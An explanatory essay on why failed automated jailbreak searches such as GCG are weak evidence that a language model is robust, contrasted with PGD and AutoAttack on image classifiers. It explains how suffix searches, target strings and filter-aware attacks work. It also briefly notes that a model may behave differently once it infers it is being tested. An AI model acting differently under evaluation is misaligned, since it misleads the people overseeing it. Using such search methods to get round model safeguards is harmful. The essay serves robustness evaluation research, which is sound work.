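# Why failed discrete jailbreak searches give weak evidence of language model robustness

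## What a failed attack can and cannot show

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. People write jailbreaks by hand, and researchers also write programs that search for them. Researchers mostly use these programs as tests. They run one against a model, sometimes with a new defence added, and publish the share of harmful requests on which it succeeded. If the share is close to zero, they tend to call the model robust, meaning that it keeps refusing even when someone chooses the input to make it comply.

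The habit of treating a failed attack as evidence of robustness comes from research on image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" or "stop sign" to a picture. An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a model behave wrongly, and a jailbreak is one kind. Researchers treat the failure of one attack on classifiers, projected gradient descent (PGD), as good evidence of robustness within stated limits. They trust no jailbreak search this much. When one fails, the model may be robust or the search may have been weak, and the published number looks the same in both cases.

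### The parts of a robustness test

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are pieces of text such as words, word fragments and punctuation marks. They come from a fixed list that often has between 30,000 and 250,000 entries. An attacker changing a prompt therefore has to swap one token for another, and cannot adjust the text by a tiny amount the way one can slightly brighten a pixel in an image.

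A threat model specifies what an attacker may change and see, and what resources they may use. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, a claim that a defence works is either impossible to disprove or easily disproved by an attack outside limits that the defenders never wrote down. Attacks on images are usually limited to changing each pixel by no more than a small amount. Text has no equally natural limit. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, let their attacker write up to thirty tokens inside the user's messages, but not change the earlier conversation or the markers that a chat application inserts between speakers. Other researchers set different limits. *Position* (2025) argues that adversarial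 research on language models is making no progress, partly because its problems are defined more vaguely.

What an attacker knows depends mostly on access. White-box access means having the model's parameters, which lets the attacker compute gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change any number inside the model. An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and see the model's outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides black-box access further by whether the attacker sees the probability of each possible next token or only the finished text. A model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box attacker, but the reverse does not follow.

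An automatic attack needs a number to improve, and that number is the loss. Against a classifier the attacker pushes the loss up, since a high loss means a wrong label. Carlini and Athalye's group define robustness through the worst case: for each input, take the highest loss that any permitted change can produce, then average over inputs. Jailbreak searches usually turn the sign round. They push down a loss which is low when the model is likely to begin its answer with some fixed agreeing phrase, the target string. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, write the task as

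minimise L(f(x′)) over all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ b,

where x is the original prompt, x′ the altered one, f the model together with whatever defence surrounds it, L the loss, D a measure of how much the attacker changed, and b the limit on that change. Both versions ask for the best value over everything the threat model permits. An actual attack returns the best value it came across.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which a judge counts the attack as successful. The judge may be a rule that looks for certain words, a trained classifier, another language model, or a person. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) treats the ASR as a statistical estimate of a success probability, which must first be defined using a threat model. Some evaluations, such as *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), divide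 by attempts instead of requests. If an attack succeeds once in a thousand tries on every request, its ASR is 0.1% by attempts and, given enough tries, close to 100% by requests.

### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

One successful attack proves that an adversarial input exists, and anyone with the same model and settings can rerun the prompt to check. A failed attack doesn't prove that no such input exists. In 2023, Carlini and Nasr's group found that older text attacks mostly failed against a chatbot with safety training. They wrote that either the model was truly robust or the attacks were too weak to measure its robustness. The failures were consistent with both explanations.

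Computer security had this problem long before language models. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure, because a system without known flaws may have flaws nobody has found. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) concludes that security claims have to develop through counterexamples. According to Nasr and colleagues, an experiment evaluating a language model can at most try hard to break the defence and fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same point about red-teaming, in which a group of evaluators looks for a system's weaknesses. Finding no risks does not imply that the risks are low, especially when the evaluators had little access or few resources.

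Herley's asymmetry is also a problem for critics of robustness claims. If no observation can establish that a model is secure, then none can refute the claim that it is insecure, so a critic who answers every failed attack with "there may be a better one" cannot be proven wrong. The possibility of a better attack therefore settles little by itself, and it is more useful to ask how likely the failed attack was to miss a working jailbreak.

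A reported success proves that a model can be jailbroken only if the judge was right. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) compared judges on seven jailbreak methods and three models. For one method, DeepInception, a fine-tuned classifier counted no successes in 150 cases, while a judge built on the language model Qwen3 counted 56. Without independent labels for the individual answers, nobody can tell how many of the 56 were real. A person can confirm a reported success by reading the answer and finding in it what the request asked for.

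Suppose the judging is accurate. Let the true robustness R be the share of harmful requests for which no adversarial prompt exists within the threat model, and let the measured robustness R_A be the share on which attack A failed. Every request that A broke has an adversarial prompt, so R_A is an upper bound on R for any attack A. Running more attacks, and counting a request as broken if any of them broke it, can lower this bound but never raise it.

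Measurements by Chen and colleagues show how loose the bound can be. They attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, behind a filter meant to catch prompts made of improbable text, using fifty harmful requests and three random seeds. A 100-step search that did not account for the filter while optimising succeeded on 8.0% of requests, which puts R at or below 92%. Against the same model and filter, a 100-step search that did account for the filter succeeded on 88.0%, lowering the bound to 12%. With up to 500 steps, it succeeded on 99.3%, lowering the bound to 0.7%. All three bounds are correct, but someone who had seen only the first would probably have concluded that the defence works.

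The missing quantity is the attack's detection power, written d: the probability that the attack finds an adversarial example when one exists. If d is the same for every breakable request and the judge makes no errors, the expected success rate is

ASR = d × (1 − R).

If an attack has a measured success rate of 5% and breaks 95% of the breakable requests (d = 0.95), about 5.3% of all requests are breakable. If it breaks only 11% of the breakable requests (d = 0.11), the same success rate means that about 45% of all requests are breakable.

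### How far one failure should move belief

The same quantity settles what to make of a single failed attack. Consider one model and one harmful request, and let r be the probability, before the test, that the model is robust on that request. If it is robust, the attack fails for certain. If it is not, the attack fails with probability 1 − d. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of robustness after a failure:

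P(robust | failure) = r / (r + (1 − r)(1 − d)).

With even starting odds, r = 0.5, a failed attack with d = 0.95 raises the probability that the model is robust from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), about 95%. With d = 0.11, the probability rises only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.89), about 53%. Both values of d are illustrative, but the lower one is close to the 11.1% pass rate that Carlini and colleagues measured in 2023 for an older search on problems with known solutions. Other starting points give the following results.

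| Probability of robustness before the test | After a failure, d = 0.11 | After a failure, d = 0.50 | After a failure, d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 18% | 69% |
| 50% | 53% | 67% | 95% |
| 90% | 91% | 95% | 99% |

In the column for d = 0.11, the probability that the model is robust barely changes after a failed attack, so evaluators who trusted or doubted the model beforehand will still do so afterwards. A failure multiplies the odds of robustness by 1 / (1 − d), which is 20 for the strong attack and about 1.12 for the weak one. The failure is always some evidence of robustness unless d is zero.

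Plain random testing has very low power when failures are rare. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues consider a system that fails on one in a billion inputs. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so d is about 0.001. If we start out 50% confident that the system has no such flaw, a million clean results raise that to only about 50.025%. Testers use an adversary because searching for the failure deliberately can give a far higher d.

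For language models, we don't know d, the chance that the attack finds a weakness that exists. Suppose an evaluator thinks 0.95 and 0.11 are equally likely. The formula then uses their average, 0.53, and a 50% prior that the model is robust rises to 68%. That figure depends at least as much on the evaluator's guess about the attack as on the experiment. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) recommends a positive control, which means running the procedure on a reference model known to have the weakness and recording how often it succeeds. She writes that developers routinely build such reference models but almost none publish the resulting rate. Even a published rate may overstate how well the attack works on the model under test if that model behaves differently once it infers that it is being tested.

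Repeating a search can make up for its low power only if the failures are independent. Twenty-six independent failures at d = 0.11 would be about as strong evidence as one failure at d = 0.95, since 0.89 to the power of 26 is just under 0.05. Kaur insists that a campaign of a hundred prompts, each chosen in light of the last, is one trial, and that a second trial has to start afresh with another seed or operator. Even fresh starts may not be enough. If a search can solve only about one problem in nine, and always the same ones, repeating it on any of the others adds no evidence.

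The formula above holds only if an attack never "succeeds" against a robust model. An unreliable judge will sometimes report such a success, and Kaur's more general version allows for this. If the procedure reports success with probability q₁ against an unsafe model and q₀ against a safe one, a failure multiplies the odds of safety by (1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁). Setting q₀ to zero and q₁ to d gives back the formula above. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, the factor is only 1.5, so a 50% prior probability of safety rises to just 60%, even though the attack looks powerful. A high success rate on known weak models is therefore not enough to make an attack's failure strong evidence of safety.

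Kaur thinks testing can be informative. If a model gave harmful answers to 1% of prompts of a certain kind, a benchmark of 520 such prompts would produce no harmful answers only about 0.5% of the time, so that result would be strong evidence against a rate that high. But it is evidence about how often harm occurs among prompts drawn in a certain way, and an attacker does not draw prompts that way.

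### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The model is robust" can stand for any of three statements:

- No adversarial prompt exists within the threat model.
- No affordable attacker finds one.
- This attack did not find one.

Each statement implies the one below it, provided the attack was within the attacker's resources, but none implies the one above it. The last statement reports what happened in an experiment. Chouldechova and colleagues would call it descriptive, whereas the other two are inferences that go beyond the observed attempts. Only a proof can establish the first, and a proof holds only under its assumptions.

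Most companies that deploy a model care about attacks that people can afford to run. Herley distinguishes what can happen from what will, since many things that could go wrong never do. Chen and colleagues likewise grant that defences whose robustness fell to almost zero under their attack may still be useful, because ordinary attackers know less than theirs did. However, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) observes that a defence is no more robust because breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues accept that security can depend on how much computation an attack needs, as it does in cryptography, but they do not count a defence as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in a day. A claim that an attack is unaffordable should therefore state a budget and a date.

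Tests often search far less than an attacker could. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested a model that ranks documents for a search engine, before and after training it to resist manipulation. One search examined at most about 8,000 altered texts per case and another about 131,000. The training seemed to reduce successful attacks much more under the smaller search than under the larger one. The smaller search's result applied only to that search, but a reader could easily have taken it to apply to attackers in general.

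Rare successes make the first two claims harder to separate. In the red-team study of Anthropic's models, fixed ways of disguising a request produced 80 confirmed harmful answers from Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 from Fable 5 (0.04%), in roughly 50,000 attempts each. If attempts were independent, an evaluator who stopped after a thousand tries on Fable 5 would have had about a two-in-three chance of seeing no success. The 17 confirmed answers refute the claim that no adversarial prompt exists. Whether they refute the claim about what attackers can afford depends on what 50,000 attempts cost and how much the answers were worth to someone.

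The detection power d also depends on the claim. For the first claim, d is the chance that the search succeeds if any adversarial prompt exists, however obscure. For the second, d is the chance that the search succeeds if an attacker with limited resources could. Prompts that take few resources to find may also be easier for the search to find, in which case a failed search supports the second claim better than the first. But attackers with limited resources include people who write jailbreaks by hand, and Nasr and colleagues report that skilled people routinely succeed where automated attacks have failed. A search over tokens may have little power to detect the prompts these people would try.

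## Why projected gradient descent is trusted as a reference attack on image classifiers

Researchers have a fairly good idea of how often their attacks on image classifiers miss a weakness that exists. They know projected gradient descent (PGD) best. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued from experiments that PGD is a "universal" attack among those that use gradients, so a classifier that withstands PGD should withstand the others too. Other researchers have since compared gradient attacks with exact answers on classifiers small enough to compute them. PGD has also failed badly on some classifiers, so researchers now usually run it together with other kinds of attacks.

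### How the attack works

CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, stores each picture as 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. A common threat model lets the attacker change each number by at most 8, a limit that papers write as 8/255. The attacker then tries to

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S,

where x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the classifier's parameters, δ the change, S the set of permitted changes and L the loss. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. It is about 0.05 when that probability is 95% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. Mądry's group call this the inner maximisation problem because they place it inside another one. To train a robust classifier, they look for the parameters θ that make this maximum as low as possible.

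PGD begins at a random point in the permitted region and repeats the update

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(θ, x(t), y)) ].

The gradient ∇L has one entry per pixel value, positive where raising that value raises the loss. The sign function keeps only each entry's direction, α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any value outside its permitted range to the nearest permitted value. With the step size of 2 that Mądry's group used on CIFAR-10, one step might change three of an image's 3,072 pixel values as follows.

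| Original value | Permitted range | Current value | Gradient | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 112 to 128 | 127 | +0.3 | 129 | 128 |
| 200 | 192 to 208 | 197 | −0.002 | 195 | 195 |
| 3 | 0 to 11 | 1 | −1.4 | −1 | 0 |

The second number moves as far as the first, though its gradient is far smaller. Over such a short step the loss is roughly linear, so if no number may move by more than α, the loss rises most when every number moves by the full α in the direction that increases it. One step changes all 3,072 numbers and takes one run of the network forwards and one backwards. In the hardest CIFAR-10 test that Mądry's group ran, PGD took 20 steps, enough for a number to cross its whole allowed range of 16 more than twice.

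### Many starting points, similar losses

PGD increases the loss until small steps no longer raise it. It may have reached only a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at nearby points but lower than at some other point in the permitted region. A neural network's loss has many local maxima, so PGD could stop at one with low loss and miss adversarial examples.

Mądry's group restarted PGD from many random points, on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In twenty runs on the same image, the loss rose in much the same way each time and levelled off after a few steps. They then ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five example images, continuing each run until its loss levelled off. For each image, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers, but the end points were about as far apart as random points in the region. PGD was apparently reaching many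 separate peaks of nearly equal height, in which case it hardly matters which one a run reaches.

From this they conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will find much better maxima than PGD does. Their experiments do not rule out isolated maxima with a much higher loss, but such maxima seem hard to find with gradients. They were therefore making the second claim from the previous section, about what an attacker can find, and leaving the first one open.

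They also trained classifiers on images altered by PGD, a method called adversarial training, and then attacked those classifiers. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. On MNIST, with changes to each pixel limited to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, robust accuracy was 93.2% against PGD with 40 steps and one start. It fell to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts, which takes fifty times the computation. On CIFAR-10, going from 7 steps to 20 lowered robust accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%, and other settings did not lower it much further.

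Restarts still helped on MNIST even though the losses were tightly grouped. An attack succeeds when it changes the classifier's decision, and if the losses lie close to the point where that happens, small differences between runs determine which ones succeed.

Similar final losses across restarts do not prove robustness, because PGD could fail in the same way from every start. For example, if a classifier's gradient is zero almost everywhere, PGD stays where it began and every run ends with about the same low loss.

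Random starts also cover very little of the permitted region. A box that spans 99% of the permitted range of each of the 3,072 numbers fills only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the region's volume (0.99 to the power of 3,072), so all 100,000 starts would almost certainly fall outside it. PGD could still enter the box, but only if the gradient leads there.

A loss that has levelled off may also be well short of the maximum. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD for 1,000 steps at each of seven fixed step sizes, and its loss tended to level off below the value that their variant, Auto-PGD, reached. Auto-PGD starts with steps of twice the pixel limit. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and continues from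 the best point so far. Auto-PGD succeeded only slightly more often than fixed-step PGD. Averaged over 43 classifiers, robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version and 54.00% under Auto-PGD.

### Checks against exact answers

For some small networks, a computer can determine whether an adversarial example exists. Many classifiers consist of linear operations and ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Once we know which units are on, the network is just a linear formula. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) encodes such a network for a solver as linear constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for each unit that could be either on or off. Most units don't need a variable because no permitted change to the image can switch them. In one MNIST network with 4,804 units, only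 about 121 per image needed one on average. Given enough time, the solver either finds an adversarial example or proves that there is none, and for this network it took about 3.5 seconds per image.

Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with these exact answers on four MNIST networks of the same design, each trained for a different pixel limit. Their error figures include images that the network misread without any attack. Subtracting those images gives the estimate of PGD's detection power d in the last column.

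| Pixel limit (scale 0 to 1) | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact worst-case error | Share of breakable images PGD broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 57% |

Starting from even odds, a failed PGD attack raises the probability that the network is robust on an image to about 90% at the limit of 0.1, but to only about 70% at 0.4.

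Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD once, from a random start, on each image that had an adversarial example within the size limit. It nearly always succeeded when a small change was enough to fool the network, but its success rate dropped sharply when the smallest sufficient change was close to the limit. They explain that the region from which following the gradient leads to an adversarial example tends to be smaller when the nearest such example is further away. They also point out that someone could exploit this by training a network whose adversarial examples mostly lie just inside the limit, so that it looks more robust under PGD than it is.

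Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, ran a similar check on the Carlini-Wagner attack, a different gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. They used Reluplex, a program that proves properties of ReLU networks, to find the true smallest change for an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units. Where Reluplex finished, the attack's changes were on average within about 12% of the smallest possible, measured by the largest change to any pixel. In many individual cases, however, the true smallest change was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's. Taking random steps before following the gradient did not help much. A small step towards the true smallest change did help, but an attacker would have to know that change already.

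The same group used Reluplex to check adversarial training. On 35 cases that Reluplex could solve for both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, adversarial training raised the average smallest change needed to fool the network from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. In 7 of those cases, it made the network easier to fool. These distances are proven, so the average gain cannot come from a failed attack. However, the result covers only a tiny network and the cases that Reluplex could finish, which were 38 of 90 for the ordinary network.

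Exact methods do not scale to the large networks people normally use. Finding the smallest adversarial change is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with network size. The evidence for projected gradient descent's reliability on larger networks is therefore indirect, and comes from how far later attacks lowered published robustness figures.

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy of Mądry's networks only a little. AutoAttack is a set of four attacks that counts an image as broken if any of them breaks it. It reduced robust accuracy from 47.04% to 44.04% on a CIFAR-10 network trained with Mądry's method, and from 89.62% to 88.50% on the MNIST network. The strongest of the four attacks on MNIST was a random search that uses no gradients. It left robust accuracy at 88.56%, while each of the two Auto-PGD variants left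 it at 90.57%. Mądry's conjecture covers only attacks that use gradients, so this result does not contradict it, but a real attacker can use other methods.

The same study includes another MNIST classifier, trained in a way that made its robustness verifiable. Its published robust accuracy was 96.38%, which AutoAttack lowered to 93.96%. A certificate, which is a proof that no permitted change can alter the decision, guaranteed at least 93.32%, so the true robust accuracy lies between 93.32% and 93.96%. Since the classifier got 98.38% of unaltered images right, AutoAttack broke at least 87% of the images that could be broken, and the original evaluation broke at most about 45%.

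### When the gradient is no guide

PGD depends on gradients, and some defences leave it without useful ones, a problem researchers call gradient masking. The classifier can still misclassify altered images, but following the gradient no longer leads to them.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR machine learning conference. All nine claimed robustness against attackers with white-box access, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking caused by a defence's design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner developed new attacks that broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the threat models the defenders had chosen. They could not reduce the robustness claimed for the other two, including Mądry's adversarial training, which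 kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence can spoil gradients. One is to use an operation that has no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually changes no digit, and the gradient is then zero. The defenders had designed a version of PGD for these discrete inputs, and a CIFAR-10 classifier that used the encoding alone kept 50% accuracy against it. Athalye and colleagues ran the encoding as normal in the forward pass but replaced it with a smooth function when computing gradients. With the same limit on pixel changes, their attack reduced accuracy to 0%. When the defenders combined the encoding with adversarial training, they measured 80% accuracy. The new attack lowered this to 30%, which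 is worse than adversarial training without the encoding.

A defence can also act at random, for instance by resizing and padding each image differently every time. The gradient from one run is then a poor guide to the next. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws, which cut one such defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Its designers had considered an attack on a larger set of random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible. The remaining type of defence passes the image through so many layers of computation that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. One defence of this type had reported 46% accuracy, and their attack reduced it to 9%.

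These defenders had tested their work against strong attacks, so the failures were hard to see from their headline figures. But there were often signs. Athalye and colleagues list five behaviours that suggest masking:

- An attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.
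- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A larger pixel limit does not bring more successes.

None of these should be possible if the attack works well. For example, an attacker with no limit could turn every picture into the same grey square, and no classifier could then label every picture correctly. The thermometer defence's own results showed the black-box sign, since examples made for another network cut accuracy to 67% while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

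Passing all five checks does not prove that the gradients are good either. Athalye and colleagues wrote that their list may not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) found that researchers had nevertheless begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, and argues that it cannot be conclusive. The paper focuses on defences that add random noise inside the network.

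### AutoAttack

Athalye and colleagues broke each defence with an attack adapted to it, which takes skill and time. Croce and Hein observed that even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines could end up with poor evaluations. They wanted a test that anyone could run without tuning, and they began with two weaknesses of ordinary PGD, one of which was the fixed step size that Auto-PGD replaces.

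The other was the cross-entropy loss. A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label and converts these scores into probabilities. If the correct label has a logit of 10 and the next two have 6 and 2, the correct label has a probability of about 98%, and the loss has a usable gradient. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves every decision unchanged, but it makes the other labels' probabilities so small that the computer rounds them to zero. The gradient then becomes exactly zero, and PGD stops moving.

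Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with a ratio. In its basic form, it is minus the gap between the correct label's logit and the highest other logit, divided by the gap between the first and third highest logits. With the numbers above, it is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5, both before and after the multiplication. It is positive only when the classifier picks a wrong label. Over the 43 classifiers, average robust accuracy was 48.53% under Auto-PGD with this loss and 54.00% with cross-entropy. Changing the loss therefore mattered more than improving the optimiser.

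AutoAttack runs both of these versions of Auto-PGD, with a variant of the ratio loss that targets particular wrong labels. The third attack, FAB (Croce and Hein, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, 2020), looks for the nearest adversarial example instead of the highest loss and does not depend on the scale of the logits. The fourth, Square Attack, is the random search that did best on Mądry's MNIST network. AutoAttack uses the same settings for every classifier.

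They tried it on 49 classifiers without random components and found a lower robust accuracy than the published one for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 for 8. For the exception, the two accuracies differed by 0.03 points, and the original researchers had run PGD with 200 steps from 180 starting points.

Individual attacks missed many adversarial examples that other attacks found. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, Auto-PGD left a robust accuracy of 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0% with the ratio loss. Running only the first would have made the classifier look like one of the most robust in the world. On another classifier, which used a discontinuous function that made gradients unreliable, FAB broke no images, the two Auto-PGD variants left robust accuracies of 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack left 20.44%.

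AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. Its combined attacks left the discontinuous classifier with 18.50% robust accuracy. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack twice as many queries and ten starts instead of one, robust accuracy was 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses it this way, listing robust accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known figure, which may come from a stronger attack. The leaderboard covered more than 120 defences when *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) described it.

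### Four conditions for a reference attack

On image classifiers, then, the failure of PGD and its successors counts as evidence because four conditions hold, at least roughly:

- Runs from different starting points end with similar losses.
- Extra computation lowers the measured robust accuracy by less and less.
- Where exact answers are available, the attack comes close to them.
- Everyone attacks within the same stated threat model.

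A useless attack can meet the first two conditions. If the gradient is zero, every run ends with much the same loss, and a thousand more steps change nothing. Checking these conditions can reveal that an attack stopped too early, but not whether it searched in the right place.

Comparing PGD's results with exact answers measures its detection power. The values above range from 57% to 89% and are lowest for images that are only just breakable. They come from small networks, mostly ones trained to make proofs easier, so applying them to a large classifier is an extrapolation. The small reductions that later attacks achieved on Mądry's networks support it. The evidence is weakest for a new kind of defence, since both masking and discontinuous functions produced failures that nobody would have predicted from the earlier networks, so an adaptive attack is still necessary after AutoAttack has failed.

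The fixed threat model makes the other comparisons possible. Croce and Hein could compare a 2020 attack with earlier results because both used the same pixel limit, and Tjeng's solver could search the whole permitted region because a pixel limit can be written as simple linear constraints. A robust accuracy measured at 8/255 applies only to per-pixel changes up to that size. Athalye and colleagues note that training on images altered within a per-pixel limit gives only limited robustness when the attacker's changes are measured differently.

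## How search over tokens works and why it does not show how close it came

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the closest equivalent to PGD as a default attack on language models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it, and researchers still use it as the baseline for automatic jailbreaks. Like PGD, GCG computes gradients, but it cannot follow them in small steps because there is no text halfway between two tokens. Instead, it uses them to choose promising replacement tokens to test.

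### One step of the search

GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix after it, usually 20 tokens long. The loss is the negative log probability that the model begins its answer with the target string, a phrase that agrees to the request and repeats it. Zou and colleagues expected that a model that began by agreeing would usually go on to answer.

At each step, GCG computes the gradient of the loss for every position in the suffix and shortlists the 256 replacements per position that should lower the loss most. It picks 512 of these swaps at random, runs the model on each altered prompt to get the actual loss, and keeps the prompt with the lowest loss. A standard run repeats this 500 times.

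Zou and colleagues note that testing every possible single-token swap and keeping the best would be ideal but is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has 640,000 single swaps (20 × 32,000). GCG uses the gradient to narrow these to 256 per position, or 5,120 in total, and tests a tenth of those. Each step therefore tests 0.08% of the possible swaps, and 500 steps test 256,000 of the roughly 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes (32,000²⁰).

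A search that tests so few of the possible inputs can still be strong if the gradient guides it well enough to reach the adversarial inputs that exist. PGD also visits almost none of the possible images.

Small changes to the search can greatly change its success rate. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, picks one position at each step and tests replacements only there, whereas GCG spreads the same number of tests over all positions. Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, produce each of 100 harmful strings exactly. GCG succeeded on 88 and AutoPrompt on 25, while two other methods, PEZ and GBDA, succeeded on none. Testing only with PEZ would have given a success rate of zero, even though prompts existed that made the model produce at least 88 of the strings.

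Searching text also takes a lot of computation. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) reports that the original attack, which optimised a suffix against two models at once, took 513,000 model evaluations. It estimates that attacks like GCG need five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. Some simple defences did well in the paper's tests, but it leaves open whether such defences work better for text than for images or whether researchers just lacked a strong enough optimiser.

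### What the gradient predicts about a distant token

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, which is a list of often several thousand numbers. The gradient measures how the loss would change if an embedding moved by a tiny amount. Swapping one token for another moves the embedding to that of the new token. PGD's steps on an image are short enough for the loss to be roughly linear along them, but the distance between two tokens' embeddings is fixed, and the loss may curve a great deal between them.

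*TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that GCG's ranking makes this worse. GCG scores each replacement by multiplying how far the embedding would move by how well that movement lines up with the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Suppose token A lies 1 unit away in the best direction, and token B lies 5 units away at an angle of 75 degrees to it. A scores 1 and B scores 5 × cos 75°, about 1.3, so GCG prefers B. But B's embedding moves 4.8 units sideways, where the gradient predicts no change and the true loss could go up or down. The paper proposes considering direction first and distance second.

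In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) measured how well GCG's gradient ranking predicts which token swaps help. They were searching for prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, rather than for jailbreaks, but GCG can do both if the loss is changed. They drew candidate swaps from the 1,024 replacements with the best gradients at each position and recorded which ones helped. Swaps near the top of this ranking were not much more likely to help than those near the bottom, but they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement because some were unusually good.

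The gradient was therefore noisy but not useless. It also consistently undervalued some tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting marks, that improved the prompt when the researchers tried them. Since GCG tests only tokens on its shortlist, it may never try such swaps. The experiment covers one small model and a different objective, so the effect on jailbreaks could be larger or smaller.

### Where no single swap helps

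Even a search that ranked single swaps perfectly could miss a successful suffix two swaps away. Suppose a suffix works only if it contains two particular tokens, and either one alone has no effect on the loss. If the current suffix contains neither, the search cannot detect that it is two swaps from success. Testing every pair of swaps is infeasible, because there are 190 pairs of positions and about a billion pairs of tokens for each. That makes roughly 195 billion combinations, about 760,000 times as many as a standard run tests.

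GCG keeps the best of its 512 candidates even if that candidate is worse than the current suffix. This lets it leave a shallow local minimum, but it can also take the search back to a suffix it has already visited. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used GCG to look for short texts that a reward model, a model that scores answers, rates very high or very low. The original algorithm tended to get caught in loops on sequences of two to five tokens, and the researchers had to modify it.

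*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests a search that sometimes randomly accepts a slightly worse suffix to try to escape local minima. On a small Llama model, this raised the success rate from 68.7% to 73.6% when every answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but the rate stayed about the same when GPT-4o judged the answers. Accepting worse suffixes more often lowered the success rate under both measures.

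### Whether restarts agree

Restarts of PGD from random points end with similar losses, which is the first of the four conditions for a reference attack. On text, different runs often end in different places. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from the same prompt on each of 50 features, chosen to include many hard ones, and varied only the random choices of which swaps to test. The median difference between a feature's highest and lowest final activation was 0.20 of the strongest activation known from ordinary text.

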